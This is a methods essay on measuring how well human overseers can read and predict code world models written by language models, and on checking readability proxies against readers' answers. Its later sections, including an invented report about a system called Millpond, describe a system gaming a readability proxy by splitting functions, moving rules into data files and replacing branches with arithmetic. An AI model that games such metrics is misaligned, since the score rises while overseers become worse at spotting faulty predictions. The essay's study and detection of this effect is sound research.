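Ai and colleagues concluded that an explanation helps only if it is short and makes the task less work than solving the problem directly. The rule for three-move wins had seven clauses when written out in full. Judging by participants' written answers, the online group could describe about two clauses and a small group of students about four. The researchers estimated these limits from the same experiment they used to test the idea, so the limits need independent confirmation. The participants also saw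 only a translation of the logic program, and they had to choose good moves rather than predict an output. Even so, the result is a good reason to include a group that doesn't see the program, since people who read it might do worse than that group.

A second comparison group should study recorded transitions instead of the program. If people can work out the corridor's rules from a few recorded moves, a high score among those who read the program is weak evidence that the code is readable. This comparison follows a standard that Donald Michie, an early machine-learning researcher, proposed in 1988. He called a learning system "ultra-strong" if it could teach people what it had learned, so that they performed better than people who had studied only the training data.

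Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, ran something close to this comparison condition. They wrote ten programs that control an agent in a small grid world, for example by making it patrol or look for green blocks. People watched an agent for 20 steps and predicted its next five actions. The researchers' system used a language model to write Python programs that might explain the observed steps, then ran the most probable ones to predict the next actions. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, either for the next action (p = 0.31) or for several actions. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference, since a companion study with the same set-up had only 25 predictors.

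People in this experiment predicted a program's output without seeing its code. The programs also choose actions rather than predict an environment. Adding a group that reads the ten programs before making the same predictions would show how much reading adds to watching, at least for this kind of program.

People can also learn an environment by playing in it. In Warrier and colleagues' experiments, participants explored a grid world with no goal, could reset it whenever they liked, and answered questions once they felt ready. The researchers wrote the 43 worlds as programs in a language called Autumn, so a study could have some people read a world's program and others play in the world, then ask both groups the same questions. But the readers would first have to learn Autumn, and these programs were not written by a language model.

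### Whether the program stays in view

Patient readers who can see the table version can score 100 percent by copying out rows, even if they haven't noticed the door. A longer corridor makes the search slower but not harder. The table version will therefore score at least as high as the rule version if readers can see the code during the test.

This may be the right result for an overseer who already doubts a particular prediction and only needs to look it up. But overseers also have to notice which predictions to doubt, and to do that they must remember something about how the program behaves. The table gives them only separate facts to remember. Once the researchers take the program away, readers of the table must recall up to twelve entries or have worked out the rules themselves, while readers of the rule version need to remember four rules.

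Counterfactual questions about the input, such as what would change if the walker had the key, do not solve the problem, because the reader of the table can answer them by looking up another row. A tight time limit would help with a large table, but it would also penalise people who calculate slowly.

The best solution is to test people both from memory and with the program in front of them. Readers study the program, answer one set of questions without it, then get it back and answer a second set. The memory questions should come first because the open-book questions give people more time to study the code. Readers should be told at the start that the program will be taken away, since people study differently when they expect to be tested from memory.

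Hase and Bansal (2020) offer some evidence in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that this choice matters. They tested five kinds of explanation for neural networks that classified movie reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as high or low. Thirty-two undergraduates, some of whom took part twice, gave 2,166 answers in total.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for new cases from memory. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the answers for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw a case and the network's answer, and predicted its answer for a slightly altered case. They then repeated this with an explanation of the original answer beside the question. The table gives the change in accuracy after participants saw the explanations, in percentage points,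 with the 95 percent margin of error.

| Explanation | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| LIME: weights for the most influential words or values | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor: a condition that makes the answer very likely | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype: the most similar known case | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary: changes that would reverse the answer | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
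| All four together | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Prototypes helped only in the test that showed them beside the question. Hase and Bansal suggest that this placement may be why they helped, and some participants reported trouble remembering what they had learned for the forward test. But participants answered different questions in the two tests, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

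The only other clear gain came from LIME on the income data, where accuracy rose by 11.3 points across both tests. The paper reports 20 such comparisons, many based on the same answers, and about one in 20 would appear significant by chance. Participants also saw every question twice, so some of the gain could come from seeing the questions again. A separate group without the explanation would avoid this problem.

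None of the participants read the networks, since they would have learned nothing from doing so, and every question had two possible answers. This study is therefore less like the missing one than Zi and colleagues' experiment is. It is valuable for its design, which did more than earlier studies to prevent people from getting the right answer for the wrong reason.

### Five kinds of question

Different questions test different uses of a program. The examples below use the rule version of the corridor program, and the last column shows what a reader would answer if they understood everything except the door.

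| Kind of question | Example | Correct answer | Reader who missed the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | The walker is in cell 2 without the key and moves right. Where is it now? | Cell 2, no key | Cell 3, no key |
| Counterfactual | With the key, a walker in cell 2 who moves right reaches cell 3. What happens without the key? | Cell 2, no key | Cell 3, no key |
| Several steps ahead | From cell 2 without the key, the walker moves right, then left. Where is it now? | Cell 1, with the key | Cell 2, no key |
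| Actions that lead to a state | What is the shortest way from cell 2 without the key to cell 4? | Left, right, right, right | Right, right |
| Planted change | A walker in cell 2 without the key moves right twice. The record shows cell 2, then cell 3 without the key. Which step contradicts the program? | The second | The first |

The next-state question is the basic one, and a study with time for only one kind of question should use it. The counterfactual question follows Hase and Bansal's design.

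When a question covers several moves, a reader can make a mistake and still predict the correct final state. Suppose the walker starts in cell 2 without the key, moves right once and then left three times. It bumps into the door, picks up the key in cell 1, reaches cell 0 and bumps into the wall. A reader who has missed the door predicts that the walker goes to cell 3, back to cell 2, on to cell 1 for the key and finally to cell 0. The actual and predicted paths both end in cell 0 with the key. Asking for the state after every move reveals the mistake, as does choosing a sequence for which the two final states differ.

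For the fourth kind, a script can run the reader's actions through the program and check whether they lead to the requested state. This is fairer than comparing them with a single reference answer, because several routes may be equally short. Asking for only one action would be a weaker test in the corridor, because a reader who guessed would be right half the time.

Warrier and colleagues used questions similar to the last two kinds. In their planning task, people had to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement. In their change-detection task, one of the world's rules changed during play, and people had to report the first step at which it did. They got full marks for a correct report, partial marks for a late one and none for a premature one. For a code world model, testers can plant the change in a record of play, as in the table. An overseer who compares a program's predictions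 with what really happened has much the same task.

### Sampling questions by rule

The door affects only one of the corridor's twelve possible transitions. If a test draws six of the twelve at random, it has a 50 percent chance of leaving out the door, and a reader who missed the door then scores 100 percent. In the 50-cell corridor, a test of ten questions drawn at random from 102 leaves out the door 90 percent of the time.

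Drawing the questions from recorded play can make this worse. A player who moves at random from the starting position bumps into the locked door once on average before stepping left and finding the key, and in half of all games never bumps into it. In a record of 100 random moves, about one would test the door rule, and a skilled player who goes straight for the key would produce none.

The questions should therefore be stratified, meaning that each rule gets its own set. A script can find them by removing a rule from the program and running both versions on the same inputs. Any input that produces different outputs can be used as a question about that rule. For the corridor's twelve transitions, this gives the following counts.

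| Rule removed | Transitions with a different answer | Score of a reader who missed this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Move | 9 | 25% |
| Wall | 2 | 83% |
| Door | 1 | 92% |
| Key | 1 | 92% |

The counts add up to 13 because the question about the first step left from cell 2 depends on both the move rule and the key rule, so it is counted twice. It belongs in the set for the key rule, since eight other questions depend only on the move rule.

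If each rule gets the same number of questions, a reader who missed the door scores 75 percent overall and zero on the door. The door score is more useful because it identifies the rule that the program did not make clear. Only one single-step question about the door is possible in play, but short sequences of moves allow more questions. "Right, left" and "right, left, right" from the starting position both have different answers with and without the door.

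A stratified score does not estimate how often a reader would be right in ordinary use. That takes a weighted average,

$$A = \sum_r \frac{n_r}{n}\,a_r$$

where $a_r$ is the reader's accuracy on single-step questions about rule $r$, $n_r$ is the number of transitions assigned to that rule, and $n$ is the total. For the reader who missed the door, the eight move questions, two wall questions, one door question and one key question bring $A$ back to eleven twelfths. If some transitions are far more common than others, their frequencies should replace the counts. It is worth reporting both scores, because a rarely used rule may still be the one that matters for safety.

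Larger programs have too many rules to test one person on all of them. The full system's programs in *OPINE-World* average 61 functions, so three questions per function would come to 183 for an average program. A study could give each reader a different random selection of functions, as long as several readers answer questions about each function. Some questions should also test pairs of rules whose order affects the result, because a reader may know both rules and still apply them in the wrong order.

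Questions should also cover states that cannot occur in play, because a program's mistakes can go unnoticed there. For example, the three corridor versions do not all give the same result when a walker without the key moves left from cell 4, and the table version stops with an error. Readers therefore need to be able to answer "error", as in Zi and colleagues' study. Scores on these questions should go in a separate column, because the correct answers differ between versions.

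### Scoring the answers

Scoring answers against the program instead of the environment makes little difference if the program is nearly always right. The draft without a door differs from the real corridor in only one of twelve transitions, so someone who knows how locked doors work can score 92 percent without reading the code.

Hase and Bansal prevented this by balancing their questions. The network was right on half of them and wrong on the rest, so a participant who always gave the true answer would score 50 percent. Researchers can balance a test of a world model in the same way if they know some of its errors. For the corridor draft, they can add questions about sequences such as "right, left", where the program and the environment also disagree. If the program has no known errors, the researchers can plant some and tell readers that the program may be wrong. They should then report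 that they tested an altered program.

An answer should count as correct only if the whole state is correct. Under this rule, someone who always answers that nothing changes gets three of the twelve corridor transitions right. If the key earned a separate mark, the same person would get eleven of the twelve marks for it, because the walker picks up the key only once. In worlds with many values, partial marks would make everyone look competent. Scores for individual values can still help with diagnosis if they cover only values that change or that the reader wrongly expected to change.

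Readers should have to answer every question. If they can skip the hard ones, a program that they understand only in easy cases could still get a high score. Typed answers are also better than multiple choice because they are harder to guess.

### Time, confidence and the number of readers

A study should record how long people take to read the program and to answer each question. It can give everyone the same reading time or let them take as long as they like. A fixed limit measures what people can learn from each program in, say, ten minutes, so a long program will score worse because of its length. Without a limit, people may answer just as accurately about a harder program but take longer. Hase and Bansal let people read at their own pace, but noted that a study could equally well control the time.

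Readers should give a confidence judgement with each answer, because an overseer who is sure and wrong will not check. If they give their confidence as a probability $p$ that the answer is right, the Brier score is the average of $(p - o)^2$, where $o$ is one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence contributes 0.81, and one given with 50 percent contributes 0.25. Few of the students in Zi and colleagues' study realised that they had answered from the description, which shows why confidence is worth measuring.

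Confidence in a particular answer is more informative than a general rating of the explanation or the code. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the network gave its answer. For the movie reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings may therefore be only weakly related to accuracy, or unrelated to it.

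Readers can also describe the program's rules in their own words at the end of the test. These descriptions help explain wrong answers but are a poor substitute for predictions. In Ai and colleagues' experiments, nobody described the strategy for three-move wins well, yet 48 to 74 percent of the moves they were describing were correct, depending on the group.

Hase and Bansal's margins give a rough idea of how many readers such a study needs. The LIME result on the income data rests on 179 answers and has a margin of about nine points. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many answers, or about 720, which is 60 readers per group if each answers twelve questions. The study would need five groups, or 300 people: one group for each of the three corridor versions, one that sees only recorded transitions, and one that sees neither a program nor transitions. This is probably an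 underestimate, because Hase and Bansal compared people with themselves, and comparisons between groups are less precise. Still, it is well below the 517 people whom Warrier and colleagues recruited.

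## Checking whether a proxy tracks readers

Checking a proxy requires many programs, each with a proxy value and a score from a prediction test. A study with 300 readers and three corridor programs could establish which program people predict best, but it could hardly test a proxy, because a measure that ranked the programs at random would have a one-in-six chance of matching the readers' order.

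### Counting programs, not answers

If 60 people read the arithmetic version and answer twelve questions each, the study has 720 answers but only one line count to compare them with. The extra answers make the program's average score more precise, but an analysis that treats them as 720 separate pieces of evidence about line counts will produce p-values that are far too small. The simplest safeguard is to average the answers and times for each program first, so that each program contributes one proxy value, one accuracy score and one average time.

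The number of programs then sets the limit on what the study can detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation $r$ at the two-sided 5 percent level, a study needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2 + 3$$

programs. That is 85 programs for a correlation of 0.3 and 29 for a correlation of 0.5, however many people read each one.

The number of readers still matters, because a score based on a few people is noisy, and noise weakens the measured correlation between the proxy and readers' scores. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, and differences between programs account for a quarter of the variation in individual readers' scores.

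| Readers per program | Correlation the study would see | Programs needed | Readings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 123 | 123 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 53 | 212 |
| 12 | 0.45 | 37 | 444 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 29 | – |

A study therefore needs the fewest readings when it uses many programs and few readers for each. The harder part may be finding enough programs that can be compared fairly.

### Comparing programs that make the same predictions

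A complicated game usually needs a longer program and also leads to harder questions, so longer programs could have lower scores even if length itself didn't reduce readers' accuracy. In a made-up example, two programs for an easy game have 20 and 30 lines, and readers answer 80 and 85 percent of the questions correctly. Two programs for a hard game have 200 and 300 lines, with scores of 40 and 45 percent. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of length is −0.96 across all four programs, but in each game readers scored higher on the longer program.

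To check a proxy, researchers can compare several programs for the same environment that return the same answer to every test question. They can ask a language model to rewrite one program, then run all the versions on the questions to confirm that they agree. They then subtract each environment's average from the proxy values and from the readers' scores, and correlate the remainders. Subtracting the averages reduces the effective sample size, so using fewer versions per environment requires more programs in total. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 105 programs in 21 environments with five versions each, or about 126 programs in 42 environments with three versions each. For a correlation of 0.5, the figures are about 35 programs in 7 environments and 42 programs in 14.

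If each person reads one program from each of several environments, the analysis can also subtract each reader's average, so that a program doesn't score badly just because weaker programmers read it.

Including a few deliberately obscure programs in the test will raise the correlation for almost any sensible proxy, since everyone finds those programs hard to read. A proxy that passes such a test may still fail to correctly rank the programs a world-model system would write, which are more similar to each other.

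*From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) offers some support for comparing programs with each other. The study trained or prompted ten kinds of model to predict 12,540 human measurements of 150 Java snippets, taken from two older studies. Models that predicted the difficulty of a single snippet beat simple guessing by at most 33.4 percent on average. Models that predicted which of two snippets was easier, or whether they were about equal, beat simple guessing in 96.8 percent of the set-ups, by up to 159.8 percent.

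Part of that gap arises because 74 percent of the pieces in one of the single-piece tasks belong to the same class, so even a perfect model could improve on always guessing that class by only about 59 percent. The finding is encouraging for anyone who wants to rank versions of a program. However, all but 440 of the measurements are ratings of how readable short extracts looked, so the finding doesn't show that a model can rank versions by how well people predict their output. Sorting 50 programs into pairs gives 1,225 pairs, but no more evidence than the 50 programs provide.

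### Testing whether a proxy adds anything to length

Most proxies rise with program length, so a researcher who finds that a complicated proxy tracks readers should check whether a line count would have done as well. According to *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026), El Emam and colleagues found that most of a well-known set of software design measures no longer predicted faults once they controlled for code size, and they called such a measure "effectively a proxy for size".

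The usual check is a partial correlation, which measures how far two quantities go together after removing what each shares with a third. For proxy $x$, reader score $y$ and the logarithm of source lines $z$, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Taking the logarithm of length keeps a few very long programs from dominating. Suppose cyclomatic complexity has a correlation of −0.5 with accuracy and 0.8 with length, and length has a correlation of −0.6 with accuracy. The partial correlation between complexity and accuracy, controlling for length, is then −0.04, so complexity adds almost nothing to what length already predicts.

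This check can be too strict. If extra rules make a program both longer and harder to predict, holding length constant removes some of the rules' real effect, so the check understates how well a rule count explains why programs are hard. It is still the right test for someone deciding whether to count rules when a line count takes seconds.

Researchers should also name the main proxy before they see any scores. If someone tries 20 independent proxies that have nothing to do with readers, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes at the 5 percent level.

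### Analysing accuracy and time separately

Some studies combine accuracy and time in one score, which can hide how accurate or fast a reader was. Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, multiply the share of correct answers by $1 - t/t_{\max}$, where $t$ is the reader's time and $t_{\max}$ the longest time anyone took on that code. A reader who gets everything right in half the longest time scores 0.5, as does one who gets two thirds right in a quarter of the longest time. An overseer who has time to wait would much prefer the first reader.

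Time needs care even when used alone. In Scalabrino and colleagues' data, it ranges from 3 to 1,649 seconds, although three quarters of the times are below about 164 seconds. De Silva and colleagues left time out of their models because it varies so much from person to person. Taking logarithms and averaging over readers reduces the problem. A study should also report times for wrong answers. If only the best readers finish a hard program correctly, the times for correct answers alone will make it look easier than it is.

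### What the broad validation studies found

Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 measures, more than anyone else discussed here. The measures included cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume, line length and name quality, along with measures of the available documentation and the reader's experience. The researchers chose 50 Java methods of 30 to 70 lines from ten well-known systems so that the methods differed as much as possible on the measures. The 63 participants, mostly students but including 13 professional developers, each received eight methods and could look up anything. When a participant said they understood a method, the researchers hid it and asked three questions about it. The study produced 444 evaluations.

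The researchers dropped measures that nearly duplicated others, then correlated the remaining 73 with several outcomes. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that tends to give smaller values than ordinary correlation. For 51 of the 73 measures, every correlation was below 0.1 in absolute value.

| Outcome | Strongest single measure | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Said they understood | Longest line; years of Java experience | −0.13; 0.13 |
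| Share of correct answers | Textual coherence | −0.16 |
| Time | How irregularly conditions are spread over the lines | 0.11 |
| Correct answers and time combined | The same measure of conditions | −0.16 |

The result for textual coherence, which measures how much vocabulary the blocks of a method share, had the opposite sign to what the researchers expected. Ten measures had at least a slight correlation with time in an earlier version of the study with 324 evaluations, but only one did with 444 evaluations.

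These results count against a universal measure of readability, but they don't show that proxies fail for code world models. The researchers correlated individual evaluations instead of averages for each method. This keeps the correlations low, because a property of the code cannot explain why two people do differently on the same method. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged over readers and found much higher correlations between cognitive complexity and time. Averaging here would still have left only 50 data points, one per method, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.39 or more. The three questions asked what a name meant, what a call to another method was for, and why the code used an outside library. They didn't test whether readers could predict what the code would do, and someone could fail all three and still trace the method correctly.

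Combining measures helped somewhat. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the share of correct answers and 0.18 with time. On average, they were off by about one answer in three for correctness and about two minutes for time. These figures may be optimistic for new code, because the researchers left out only one evaluation at a time when testing the models, so other people's results on the same method stayed in the training data. A study of world models should leave out a whole environment at a time, so that the test programs are new to the predictive model.

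Scalabrino and colleagues also report that Trockman and colleagues reanalyzed data from an earlier Scalabrino study. The reanalysis model had a 64 percent chance of ranking an evaluation with at least two correct answers above one with fewer, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Later models by Scalabrino and colleagues reached 72 percent.

The data also support using answers instead of ratings. In 304 of the 440 evaluations that De Silva and colleagues reused, readers claimed to understand the method, but in 89 of those 304 they then answered at most one of the three questions correctly.

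### Differences between readers

Scalabrino and colleagues found that scores varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person. In *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*, Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues (2025) argue that readers' skills matter much more than the code. In the 2023 study they repeated, three master's students with similar experience fixed faults in 28 Java methods. Models based on measures of the code predicted how long this took with a typical error of 27 to 32 percent. When seven undergraduates worked on the same methods, the best models were off by 42 and 48 percent, and no measure visibly correlated with time. On eight of the methods, one student succeeded where at least one other failed.

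Samples of three and seven people are too small to settle the matter. The students in the second study timed themselves, and the models covered only successful repairs. Kapitsaki and colleagues found the same wide differences between people in Scalabrino and colleagues' data, but each participant there had read a different selection of methods, which could explain some of the spread.

Even if their conclusion is right, a proxy could still be useful. Differences in readers' skill add noise to each program's score, but they don't systematically favour any program if the study assigns readers at random. This noise is a good reason to recruit readers with similar experience or have each reader read several programs, and to report which the study did.

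Readers in a validation study should also have had no part in writing or prompting the programs. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 developers rated how well they understood code they had written themselves and code they had produced with a language model. Eighteen gave both the same rating, twelve rated their understanding of their own code higher, and three rated their understanding of the generated code higher. These developers had all helped produce the code they rated, so an overseer who sees a program for the first time may well understand it less.

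### Building a proxy from readers' answers

Researchers can use readers' answers to work out what a proxy should count, instead of testing an existing measure. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues did this for mathematical expressions in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020). They generated 1,000 random formulas and surveyed research groups and users of Reddit and Twitter online. Each respondent answered eight multiple-choice questions with four options each. Half of the questions tested simulatability by asking for a formula's approximate output or its graph. The other half asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether its value stays within limits. Respondents also rated their confidence on a four-point scale. The survey received 334 responses, for a total of 2,672 answers.

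The researchers described each formula by four counts and merged the answers for formulas with identical counts. After they dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, 73 groups remained. For each group they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, and fitted a weighted sum to the result as a percentage:

$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{nao} - 4.5\,n_{naoc}$$

Here $\ell$ is the size of the formula, counting every variable, constant and operation, and $n_o$ is the number of operations. The number of operations outside ordinary arithmetic, such as sine, is $n_{nao}$, and $n_{naoc}$ is the number of times one of these is applied directly to another. Adding one more variable with a plus sign lowers the score by 0.9 points. Taking the sine of a sum lowers it by 4.1, and taking the sine of a cosine lowers it by 8.6, although each sine adds only one symbol to the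 formula's size.

The fitted formula accounted for about half of the variation in groups left out of the fitting. That is a good result for four counts, but the formula was tested on average scores for formulas with the same counts, so it would predict a single formula's score less well.

The target is a bigger problem. It multiplies accuracy by confidence, so a group of readers who are 60 percent right and completely sure scores 60, while an equally accurate group with sensible doubts scores less, even though the second group is safer for an overseer. The target also mixes two kinds of question, so nobody can tell from the formula which features make outputs hard to work out.

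A similar study for code world models could use accuracy on a prediction test as its target and fit separate formulas for time and confidence. It might count the steps of each type that a question requires, the rules that apply together, and the exceptions. It should use only a few counts, as Virgolin and colleagues did, because a hundred programs are too few to fit dozens of weights. The weights for sines would not carry over, and the survey's formulas had no conditions or stored state.

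### Rewarding a system for a good proxy score

Virgolin and colleagues also searched for expressions that fitted data well and scored well on their formula, and compared the results with those of a search that minimised size. The expressions found using the formula often fitted better and tended to contain fewer sines and similar operations. On two datasets about heating and cooling buildings, they were about twice as long at one of the trade-off levels the researchers compared. The researchers judged by inspection that the most complex of them were at least as easy to interpret, but did not show them to survey respondents.

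That step matters because picking programs by their proxy score makes the proxy overstate the gain for readers. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with reader accuracy, and a system writes 100 candidates and keeps the one with the best proxy score. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the winner will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy but only about 1.25 above the mean in reader accuracy. This assumes that the system writes the same kinds of program as before. A system that learns what the proxy leaves out can raise its score without helping readers.

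Some work defines readability by features of the code alone. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) defines readable generated code by frequent comments, conventional names and low cyclomatic complexity (few branches), and steers a language model towards these by adjusting its internal activity. Code can meet this definition without people being better able to predict what it does.

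Three ways to improve a score without improving the program are easy to foresee for code world models.

Splitting a function with 40 decisions into eight functions with five each lowers the maximum cyclomatic complexity from 41 to 6. The total stays at 40 decisions, but a reader has to open more functions to answer a typical question. Reporting both the total and the number of functions a reader has to open therefore reveals the split.

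**Moving facts into data.** A line count misses a table that has been moved to a separate file, but a count of the tokens in every file the program loads includes it. Testing the program with a data file for a different level also helps. The same rules should work with the new file if it holds only facts such as the door's position, but if it has to list every transition again, the file contains the rules.

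**Replacing branches with arithmetic.** A script can search the syntax tree for comparisons used as numbers. It would find two in the arithmetic version of the corridor program, `(s == 3)` inside a multiplication and `(s == 1)` inside `|`, and none in the rule version. The number of steps per question would also stay high when the branches disappear.

Such checks find only the tricks someone has thought of. Studies cited in *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026) found that some small confusing patterns in code raise people's error rates by as much as 60 percent. A count of lines or decisions would miss many of these patterns. The only general safeguard is to test new readers on the optimised programs. Researchers can pair each optimised program with the one the system wrote for the same environment before the reward was introduced. Detecting an average change half as large as the standard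 deviation of the changes takes about 34 pairs.

### An invented report

In this made-up example, a system called Millpond writes code world models for small puzzle games. Its developers collected five versions of the program for each of 21 games, 105 programs in all. They recruited 126 programmers, who each read five programs, all for different games, so every program had six readers. The readers answered some questions from memory and others with the program in view. With the two kinds of question weighted equally, they got 71 percent right on average. A group that saw only a description of the states and actions got 55 percent.

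The table gives correlations within games, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Proxy | Accuracy | Accuracy, length held constant | Log time, length held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log source lines | −0.25 (−0.44 to −0.04) | – | – |
| Total decisions | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.01) | −0.03 (−0.25 to 0.18) | 0.08 (−0.14 to 0.29) |
| Steps per question | −0.45 (−0.61 to −0.26) | −0.39 (−0.56 to −0.20) | 0.37 (0.16 to 0.54) |

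The developers then rewarded Millpond for programs that need few steps per question, counting each table lookup as one step. They tested new readers on 36 pairs of programs from before and after the change.

| Average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per question | 9 | 5 |
| Tokens in the code | 420 | 260 |
| Tokens in data files | 140 | 910 |
| Correct from memory (%) | 66 | 58 |
| Correct with the program in view (%) | 76 | 88 |

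The numbers support some of the claims that the developers might want to make.

| Claim | Do the numbers support it? |
|---|---|
| People learn something from reading the programs. | Yes. They score 16 points higher than people who have not read them. |
| The programs are readable. | Only against a stated standard, since readers get 29 percent of the answers wrong. |
| Of two ordinary versions for the same game, the one with fewer steps tends to be easier to predict, even at equal length. | Yes, for similar games and readers. |
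| Counting decisions is pointless if the length is known. | No. The interval still allows a modest effect. |
| A program with five steps per question will be easy to predict. | No. Within a game, steps leave about 80 percent of the variation in accuracy unexplained. |

Judging whether the reward made Millpond's programs more readable requires looking at the two accuracy scores separately. Readers became better at looking up an answer but worse at remembering what the program does, even though the average of the two scores rose from 71 to 73 percent. The number of tokens in data files rose more than sixfold, so Millpond had probably replaced rules with tables. An overseer could check a prediction they already doubt more reliably than before, but would be worse at noticing which predictions to doubt.
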